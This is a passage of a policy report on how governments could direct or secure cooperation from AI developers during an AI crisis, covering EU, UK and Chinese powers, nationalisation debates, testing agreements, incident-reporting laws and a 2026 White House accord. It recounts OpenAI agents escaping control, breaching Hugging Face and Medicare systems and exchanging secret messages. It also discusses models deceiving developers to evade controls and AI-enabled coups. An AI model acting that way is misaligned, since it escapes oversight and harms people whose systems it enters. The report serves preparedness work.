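In the American example, the Commission would have clearer authority than officials in Washington but would probably act more slowly. It must let the developer respond, and it may begin with a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer commitments. These steps protect companies from arbitrary orders like the one Anthropic complained of, but they could easily take longer than a day.

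The Act also has security gaps. It generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not have covered the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, so the German or French government would still lead the response to an attack on its territory. A recall in Europe also would not shut down a copy running on a server in Texas.

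### Britain

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers broad emergency powers, which they have never used. They can make regulations when an event threatens serious damage to people, the environment or the country's security. The regulations can ban activities and allow officials to requisition or destroy property. Parliament must approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. Ministers could plausibly use these powers to order a data centre in Britain to switch off a model, but only if existing laws were inadequate or too slow.

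The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would give ministers more specific powers. They could direct operators of essential services, including large data centres, to act against a threat to national security. These powers would apply more directly to the data centres running a model than to its developer. They would help if a dangerous model was running in Manchester, but much less if British hospitals were using one that ran in Virginia.

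### China

The Chinese state has many more ways to control its companies. Developers must register their models and pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist with intelligence work. The Communist Party has branches inside large private companies. State bodies also hold small stakes in some of these companies, including a ByteDance subsidiary, and these stakes carry special rights.

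Officials can also act fast. In July 2021, China's internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed its shares in New York. Didi complied, and about a year later it paid a fine of roughly $1.2 billion. A Chinese developer that received a similar order would be unlikely to challenge it in court the way Anthropic challenged the Pentagon.

This control has limits. The registration rules mainly cover services for the public, so regulators may know less about a model that a company is still testing. Chinese developers have also published the weights of many of their best models, and neither Beijing nor Washington can recall those. Although the state can shut down any company on request, it first has to learn of a problem, and staff who fear punishment may be slow to report a mistake. In Wuhan in early January 2020, the police reprimanded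 the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19.

### A forecast that strict rules would fail

In January and February 2025, Romanosky and colleagues at RAND asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure that might prevent an AI catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which the experts answered the same questions in three rounds and could change their minds between rounds.

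The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and became more sceptical of their feasibility as the rounds went on. They rated rewards for finding and disclosing risks, along with voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

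That forecast has held up reasonably well for legislation. It looks less accurate for government action in general, because a year and a half later the administration restricted one company's models with a letter. However, the experts were judging how to prevent a catastrophe, and officials who believe one is imminent may take steps they would not otherwise propose. The study was also small, and the same experts might answer differently now that the incidents of 2026 have happened and the largest developers have begun asking for binding rules.

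### Should the state run AGI development?

A government that owned the most capable models would not need a legal way to command their developer. It could gain ownership by creating its own AGI project, taking over a company, or merging several companies into one body. Buying a minority stake, by contrast, might bring in money and information but not control.

The best-known argument for a government takeover is security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect its model weights from Chinese spies, and that it would be reckless to leave a chief executive in command of superintelligence. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to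 leaving it with oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it.

Aschenbrenner's claim about spies is plausible, because intelligence agencies have more experience guarding secrets than technology companies do. His claim about control is harder to assess. OpenAI owned the agents that escaped in 2026 and had full authority over them, but it still misread the warnings. A public official running the same project would also have needed better monitoring.

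Some people in the industry have considered a merger. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reported that Sam Altman described three possible futures to OpenAI's staff in 2026. In one, an international agency would inspect AI systems, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. In another, the large developers would merge or work under a single organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply models to its member countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the third, one developer's self-improving AI would give it so much economic power that it could deny computing power to everyone else.

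Altman reportedly mentioned the last of these only for completeness. He also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors, which shows why a voluntary merger is unlikely. The CERN comparison also has a weakness, because CERN publishes its results, while a merged AGI project would have to keep its most important result, the model weights, secret.

Critics of a state project worry most about concentrated power. Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argued in 2024 that a single Western project would remove the checks that competing developers place on one another. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which she wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, points out that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and that AI could eventually do those jobs without refusing. A private company could misuse such a system too, but a government already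 has an army and a police force.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates this worry. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could punish the company for its limit on mass surveillance, but he could not simply order its engineers to remove the limit. The director of a government laboratory who refused the same request could be fired that day.

Adam Thierer objects to state control more generally in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management, or even government ownership, in the name of safety and jobs. This pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that they are always wrong. The United States did adopt government ownership for one dangerous technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government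 owned all the material that could fuel a nuclear weapon.

Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) also criticizes partial ownership, accusing Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. That charge has no bearing on safety, but such stakes might not make AI safer, because a government that profits from a model has less reason to suspend it. Officials in RAND's European exercises were already reluctant to damage FlowGPT's developer, which their own state had funded.

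A secret government project might also lose talent. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, about 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions were originally from China, slightly more than the 37 percent from the United States. Many of those from China could not get a security clearance. The United States once lost Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, after officials accused him of communism in 1950 and took away his clearance. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles.

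Rivals might respond before the project had produced anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would see an American "Manhattan Project" as a bid for permanent dominance and might sabotage it. A private race could provoke the same fear, since Chinese leaders may already assume that American companies work for the US government, but a national programme with a public budget would remove any doubt that the government was involved.

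In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose keeping the companies separate but joining them with leading states in an "AI cartel". Its members would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, so that others could tell military AI from civilian AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because members could sell to governments while outsiders might lose access to valuable markets. The cartel could reduce mistrust between countries, but it would not give anyone a quicker way to stop an escaped model.

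Cost is another obstacle to a takeover, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Since the 2020 budget year, Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for everything done under the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is less than a sixth of what Anthropic raised by selling only part of the company when it listed its shares in November. Congress could provide the money if it were frightened enough, but it is unlikely to do so in the first week of a crisis.

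Even a lawful emergency takeover might change little in that first week. When Truman seized the steel mills, he left the companies' presidents in charge because the government had nobody else who could run them. Officials who took over an AI developer would probably also have to leave its managers in charge, and to ask its engineers for the same records they would have needed without a takeover.

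## How can governments secure cooperation before a crisis?

Officials who took over a developer would still need its engineers to find and explain the right records, so it is better to agree on terms before a crisis. In the United States, a developer can let officials test its models, tell them about attacks or let an outside examiner work on site, but it can usually decline. A few state laws and the European Union's rules require companies to report serious incidents. Most of the evidence on how well such arrangements work comes from cyber defence, because governments have depended on private companies there for almost 30 years.

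### Testing agreements

The US government's testing centre signed its first agreements in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to major models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated theirs, so five developers had agreements, but Meta did not.

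Developers often give the centre a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the centre's parent institute. Testers from several agencies can then see what the model would do for someone who had broken through those safeguards, and can do some of the testing in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

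In return, companies learn about flaws in their products. In 2025, the centre's testers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers promised to let governments test their models, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet let the institute test models before release.

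In a crisis, officials would benefit from having tested an earlier version of the model and knowing which engineers to call. But NIST's description of the agreements mentions no duty to report a model's escape. The American centre also has no permanent legal standing, so a president could close it, leaving nobody to run the agreements.

### Early access under the June order

President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, created a second route to cooperation. Earlier drafts would have made government review mandatory or allowed 90 days for it. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he feared the order would hurt American companies competing with China. The final text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*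 (2026), allows up to 30 days for review and rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal analysis, suggests that participation in the order's voluntary framework could become close to mandatory, because a company that stayed out might attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. This kind of pressure gets companies to sign up, but it does much less to make them volunteer bad news afterward.

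The order also lets officials help choose the "trusted partners", such as banks and utilities, that receive a model early. This could speed up the defence of important networks, since officials may know which ones are most exposed. But Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government could use the power against companies it was quarrelling with (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that fear reasonable. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would make such favouritism easier to spot.

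So far the government has published little about how the scheme works. An official said in August that the rules were final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House had still not released them in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also describes a largely confidential process. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. There seems to be less reason to hide which companies take part, or what officials may do with a model once they have it.

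Other governments have to make their own arrangements. The European Commission confirmed on June 1 that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). That was almost eight weeks after Anthropic announced the model, and governments might not have that long in a crisis.

### Laws on reporting incidents

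California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta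 refused to sign.

The table compares the deadlines by applying them to the Medicare breach. It counts from August 12 because OpenAI had recorded the breach by then, and it generously assumes that each rule applied and was already in force.

| Rule | Deadline | Report due by | Who would have received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | August 15 | A state office in New York |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | August 17 | The European Commission's AI Office |
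| California | 15 days | August 27 | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| What OpenAI did | – | September 10 | Services Australia |

Any of the three rules would have produced a report sooner, but it would have gone to a foreign regulator. A developer could meet every deadline in the table without telling Australia anything. The regulator might pass on the warning, but that would add a step before it reached the Australian government.

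California's reporting rule would probably not have applied to the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches. Under its definitions, a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breaches injured nobody. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the law did not require a report, even though officials would want to hear about such breaches as early warnings of something worse.

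A broader definition would produce many more reports, most of them trivial. Governments could manage this by asking for a two-line notice of any unauthorised access to someone else's computers, sent to both the owner and the state, and requiring a full report only for serious cases. Jason Kwon of OpenAI has already accepted that partial information is better than none.

A law can take years to take effect after it passes. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the requirement could not take effect until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal civilian cyber agency, wrote the detailed rules. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them.

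### Auditors and embedded evaluators

A company can report only what it has noticed. An auditor can look for what the company has missed, but legislators have been reluctant to require audits. An earlier version of California's bill called for independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed the provision before passing the bill. A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2025 proposed annual audits by an outside firm. Signatories to the EU code are expected to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

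Embedded evaluators would see more than a yearly auditor would. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with access to staff messages might have connected the warning signs that separate teams at OpenAI saw in May and July. However, both commitments are voluntary, and either company could withdraw its own.

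The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They work for the government, so the plant's owner cannot dismiss them, and the commission moves them between sites so that they don't get too close to the staff. This independence from the company is the main safeguard missing from the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI.

Examiners on site can still miss a lot. The government had about 65 bank examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in one unit lost more than $6 billion. Senate investigators found that the bank had omitted important data about the unit from its regular reports. An AI developer produces far more records than a trading desk, and an evaluator can read only the records they can find through the company's systems.

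Another weakness of audits is that auditors can depend on money from the companies they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors. No equivalent board inspects auditors of AI developers.

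### What cyber defence has shown

In 1998 President Clinton asked industries that ran essential services to set up information-sharing and analysis centres, known as ISACs. Banking, electricity and many other industries now have one. A bank that detects an attack can send its ISAC the attacker's internet addresses and a copy of the malicious software, often anonymously, and the ISAC warns its other members. Membership is usually voluntary.

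These exchanges can weaken quickly if an important contributor leaves. CISA runs a free automated system for sharing signs of attack. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of signs shared through it fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Exchanges can also lose public funding. In September 2025 CISA ended its support for the centre that serves state and local governments, and the centre then began charging for membership.

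AI developers have begun something similar. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to share information about threats and flaws. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). Executive Order 14409 instead directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes.

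If an escaped agent were breaking into power companies through a single software flaw, a clearinghouse could be very useful because it could reach the software's maker and many of the victims at once. But the order limits the clearinghouse to software flaws, so a developer that noticed its agents exchanging secret messages, as OpenAI did in May, would have no such flaw to report.

CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 so that technology companies and federal agencies could plan and respond together, as well as share information. Four months later, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of products. The collaborative brought the companies together to compare what they were seeing, and CISA published a running list of affected products. The companies knew whom to contact because they had already joined.

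The collaborative also held two AI exercises in 2024 with government and industry specialists, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. The playbook is probably the closest thing the United States has to a rehearsed plan for an AI incident. It depends on companies volunteering what they know and on CISA having the staff to receive it, but CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025.

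President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry, to investigate major incidents after they happened. The board could not compel anyone to testify, but Microsoft cooperated with its investigation into how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email through the company's cloud service. In its April 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

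In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. It did not need a vote in Congress because the board rested on an executive order. The testing centre and the early access scheme could be similarly vulnerable, since Congress has not established either by law. The Microsoft report does suggest that a review body can be frank without legal powers, provided that a company has more to lose by refusing to help than by helping. A small, little-known AI developer might refuse.

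### Protection for companies that share

Fear of lawsuits can keep a company silent. Before 2000, a similar fear made companies reluctant to discuss whether their computers would mistake the new year for 1900. In October 1998, Congress passed a law that largely prevented the use of companies' statements about readiness against them in court to prove those statements false. It also gave companies limited protection from competition law.

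The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing signs of a cyberattack in the approved way, and lets competitors exchange them without breaking competition law. The Act lapsed for about six weeks in October and November 2025. Congress has since relied on short extensions, which makes it harder for companies to rely on the protection when planning.

The larger problem for AI is the Act's narrow coverage. If an escaped agent were attacking a hospital, its internet address and methods would plainly count as signs of an attack. A developer's discovery that a model had become unusually good at deceiving its testers probably would not, so the company would have to share it without the Act's protection, even though it might matter more to officials.

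Companies may also need legal protection if they act together. If three developers agreed to suspend similar models until they had fixed a common weakness, customers could accuse them of conspiring to restrict supply. The Defense Production Act's voluntary agreements could protect them from that charge, but any protection should stop well short of immunity for the damage a model has done, because immunity would give developers less reason to prevent incidents.

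Officials also need a legal framework for discussing plans with companies. Until March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security could meet regularly with infrastructure companies through a council exempt from the usual rules requiring advisory meetings to be open. After the department abolished the council, companies could still talk to officials one at a time, but discussing plans as a group became legally harder.

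### People, secure lines and rehearsals

A protected channel also needs people in government and at companies who can use it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the June order, gave security agencies 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, test models jointly, help companies vet their staff and strengthen the security of data centres.

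The memorandum also directed the government's personnel office to begin setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government. If the reserve works, an engineer from a university or testing organisation could join the response to an escaped model without months of paperwork. Officials would first have to sort out clearances and conflicts of interest. The conflicts would be most serious for engineers from the affected company, who would also be the most knowledgeable reservists.

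Britain has a modest scheme that brings people from industry into government before a crisis. Since 2017, its National Cyber Security Centre has taken part-time secondees, whose employers keep paying them. The secondees learn how the government works and can explain it to their colleagues afterwards. An AI developer could send someone one day a week, which would take very little time compared with the days that OpenAI and the Australian government lost finding the right officials.

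Ordinary telephones may not be enough for governments to reach AI developers in a crisis. The US government gives selected officials and companies priority when telephone networks are crowded, and AI developers could seek the same access. But priority calls still use the commercial networks, and the players in Robot Insurgency thought rogue agents would probably have compromised those networks. Some developers would also need a line that did not depend on commercial networks, and an employee with a security clearance who could answer it at any hour.

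Governments can use rehearsals to test whether these arrangements work. Every two years since 2011, North American electricity companies have taken part in GridEx, an exercise that simulates attacks on the grid. Technical staff practise their procedures, while chief executives and senior officials discuss the harder decisions in a separate session. RAND's AI exercises offer plenty of practice in discussing such decisions but almost none in carrying out technical procedures. In an AI version of GridEx, a developer's night shift would have to identify an escaped model from the company's records, reach the government and suspend the model in time.

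NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but the published text gives no agency a task under that name. A classified annex may do so, though companies without access to it could not prepare for their part.

### Contracts and funding

A government can use its leverage as a customer to ask for cooperation before it signs a contract. NSPM-11 requires defence and intelligence agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing intelligence about threats.

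One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or significantly change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's approval. This addresses the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, and a commander in the middle of an operation has good reason to want it. But if the developer discovered overnight that the model was leaking secrets to an attacker, it would need permission to fix or stop the copies in military use. The contract should therefore name someone who can approve an emergency change within minutes.

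Threatening to cancel a contract gives a government little leverage over a company that earns far more from other customers, as Hegseth found. The threat may also discourage a developer from admitting a problem. It would be simpler to write cooperation into every AI contract, with a named contact and duties to report escapes within 24 hours and keep the relevant records. A government that bought from several developers could require the same terms of all of them, so none would lose business by accepting.

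Grants and subsidised computing power could carry the same conditions. They should come from an agency with no stake in the developer's success, because officials in RAND's European exercises hesitated to act against a company their own state had funded.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump announced a voluntary accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, xAI's parent company. The White House released it with an executive order, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

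The accord sets out four layers of checks for each company. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, an internal team runs the controls, an outside auditor examines them, and an independent board committee oversees the whole system. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

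The accord had no published timetable until the companies met officials on December 3. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for monitoring their models by December 31, according to CNA. The process is meant to keep models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways, which is plainly a response to the summer's breaches. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, but the companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

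Better controls might have prevented the 2026 incidents or caught them earlier, but none of the four layers includes a promise to warn anyone outside the company. If OpenAI had kept every commitment, its auditor and board might have learned of the Medicare breach in August, but the Australian government might still not have heard until September.

The commitments may be easier to enforce than they look. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised an outside audit it never had would be taking a serious risk. Anthropic is now listed on the stock market, so its shareholders could also sue if it misled them about its controls. Neither remedy would help if a company kept a promise badly without deceiving anyone. To enforce the standards in that case, Congress would have to write them into law or the government would have to put them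 into contracts.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and personnel office head Scott Kupor. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. AP reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its report is due around February 1, 2027.

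The Force could fill an important gap, because Clayton is responsible for planning responses to AI-enabled threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Its membership also makes practical sense, because Bessent's department runs the clearinghouse for software flaws and Kupor's office is supposed to build the reserve of specialists.

The Force's membership could, however, discourage developers from reporting bad news. Ferguson's agency is investigating the leading AI companies, and Michael has spent much of the year fighting Anthropic. An Anthropic engineer who wanted to report an escape might worry that Ferguson or Michael would use the report as evidence against the company. The Force could reduce this worry by having a separate office receive warnings. That office would pass on what responders needed and keep the rest from investigators unless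 a court ordered otherwise.

Trump has also asked the Force to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. These aims are usually compatible, but a shutdown of the leading American model would bring them into conflict. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, promoting nuclear power while regulating its safety. Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics did not trust it to do both.

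Trump said the Force would contact AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. That gives them a chance to comment but no right to see a draft, receive a reply or take part in a rehearsal. The February report will give outsiders a first chance to judge whether the consultation mattered, if it names the groups the Force consulted and explains why it rejected their main suggestions.

In November the Justice Department created its own task force to work with Clayton's. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters. These groups may well cause the next crisis, but no person intended the attack in the Hugging Face breach, so prosecutors would have had no obvious culprit to pursue.

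### Three sets of proposals

Researchers had already recommended much of this. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, examined the federal government's readiness using scenarios about loss of control, biological weapons and attacks by hackers. It recommended that the government learn about dangers inside AI companies sooner and prepare its responses in advance. At the time, the testing centre had not yet signed its first agreements. Officials now see far more models before release, but they still hear about incidents mainly when a company chooses to tell them.

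RAND's July 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies recommended that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and which warning signs matter, decide who must tell whom, and prepare ways to contain a model. California has defined loss of control, though narrowly. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity when they cannot quickly rule out a serious alert, which is a useful rule but applies to only one company. No public federal plan yet sets out how such an alert would reach the Principals Committee.

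CNAS's November 2025 recommendations have had mixed results. The government has assigned someone to write the contingency plans CNAS wanted, and the June order improved the flow of information about models with advanced cyber capabilities. California protects some whistleblowers, but Senator Grassley's national bill has not become law. In all three cases, the government has found it easier to adopt measures for examining models than measures requiring companies to disclose information.

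### Capture, secrecy and exclusion

Closer cooperation could make officials too friendly to the companies they depend on. An official who needs OpenAI's engineers in a crisis may be reluctant to embarrass the company beforehand, and may hope to work there later. Rotating the officials who deal with each developer would help, as it does at nuclear plants. So would a waiting period before those officials could take a job with a developer.

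But a government can also go too far in avoiding ties to AI companies. Collin Burns, who directed the testing centre for four days in April, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the post. White House officials were still worried about his links to the company, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. If giving up shares is not enough, few people who have built a frontier model will qualify for such a post.

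Secrecy is harder to address because officials do need to protect some test results. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accuses the administration of paying only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. Critics cannot read the memorandum's classified annex to check whether this accusation is fair.

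Since 2015, the court that approves American intelligence surveillance has been able to call on outside lawyers with security clearances, some of them privacy specialists, to argue against the government in important cases. The President or Congress could create a similar panel for AI. Its members would read the secret rules and attend the exercises, then publish a short assessment without the sensitive details. They would know less than the officials and might lose some of their supporters' trust, but civil society would at least have someone who could object before a crisis.

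### How soon each measure would help

The table covers a case in which a model has just escaped and its developer is willing to cooperate. Nearly everything that would help on the first day takes months to prepare. Some of the measures gaining the most political support, such as audits and board committees, would help mainly before the escape or long after it.

| Means | When it would help | What it would provide | Position in early December 2026 |
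|---|---|---|---|
| Named contacts, cleared liaison staff and secure lines | Within hours | A warning, and someone able to understand it | Agencies had until October 3 to form partnerships |
| Embedded evaluators | Within hours, if officials may call them | An independent reading of the developer's records | Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit them |
| Joint exercises | Within hours, if held beforehand | Practised procedures and familiar faces | Two federal exercises in 2024; the June 2026 memorandum lets agencies hold more but does not require it |
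| Incident terms in government contracts | Within a day | A report, and preserved records | Not yet a standard term |
| Reporting laws | From one day to 15 days | A formal notice to a regulator | In force in California and the EU; New York follows in January |
| Clearinghouse and information-sharing centres | Days to weeks | Warnings to other victims, and software repairs | Ordered in June 2026, for software flaws only |
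| Testing agreements | Hours for earlier results; weeks for new tests | Knowledge of what the model can do | Five developers taking part |
| Reserve of outside specialists | Weeks, or days if already cleared | Extra people for the investigation | Ordered in June 2026 |
| Legal protection for sharing and coordinating | Within hours if in force; months if Congress must act | Fewer reasons for lawyers to delay a warning | Covers cyberattacks, through temporary extensions |
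| Outside audits and board committees | Months | Corrections to the company's controls | Due by December 31 and January 31 under the accord |
| Independent review board | Months | A public account of what went wrong | Cyber board's members dismissed in January 2025 |
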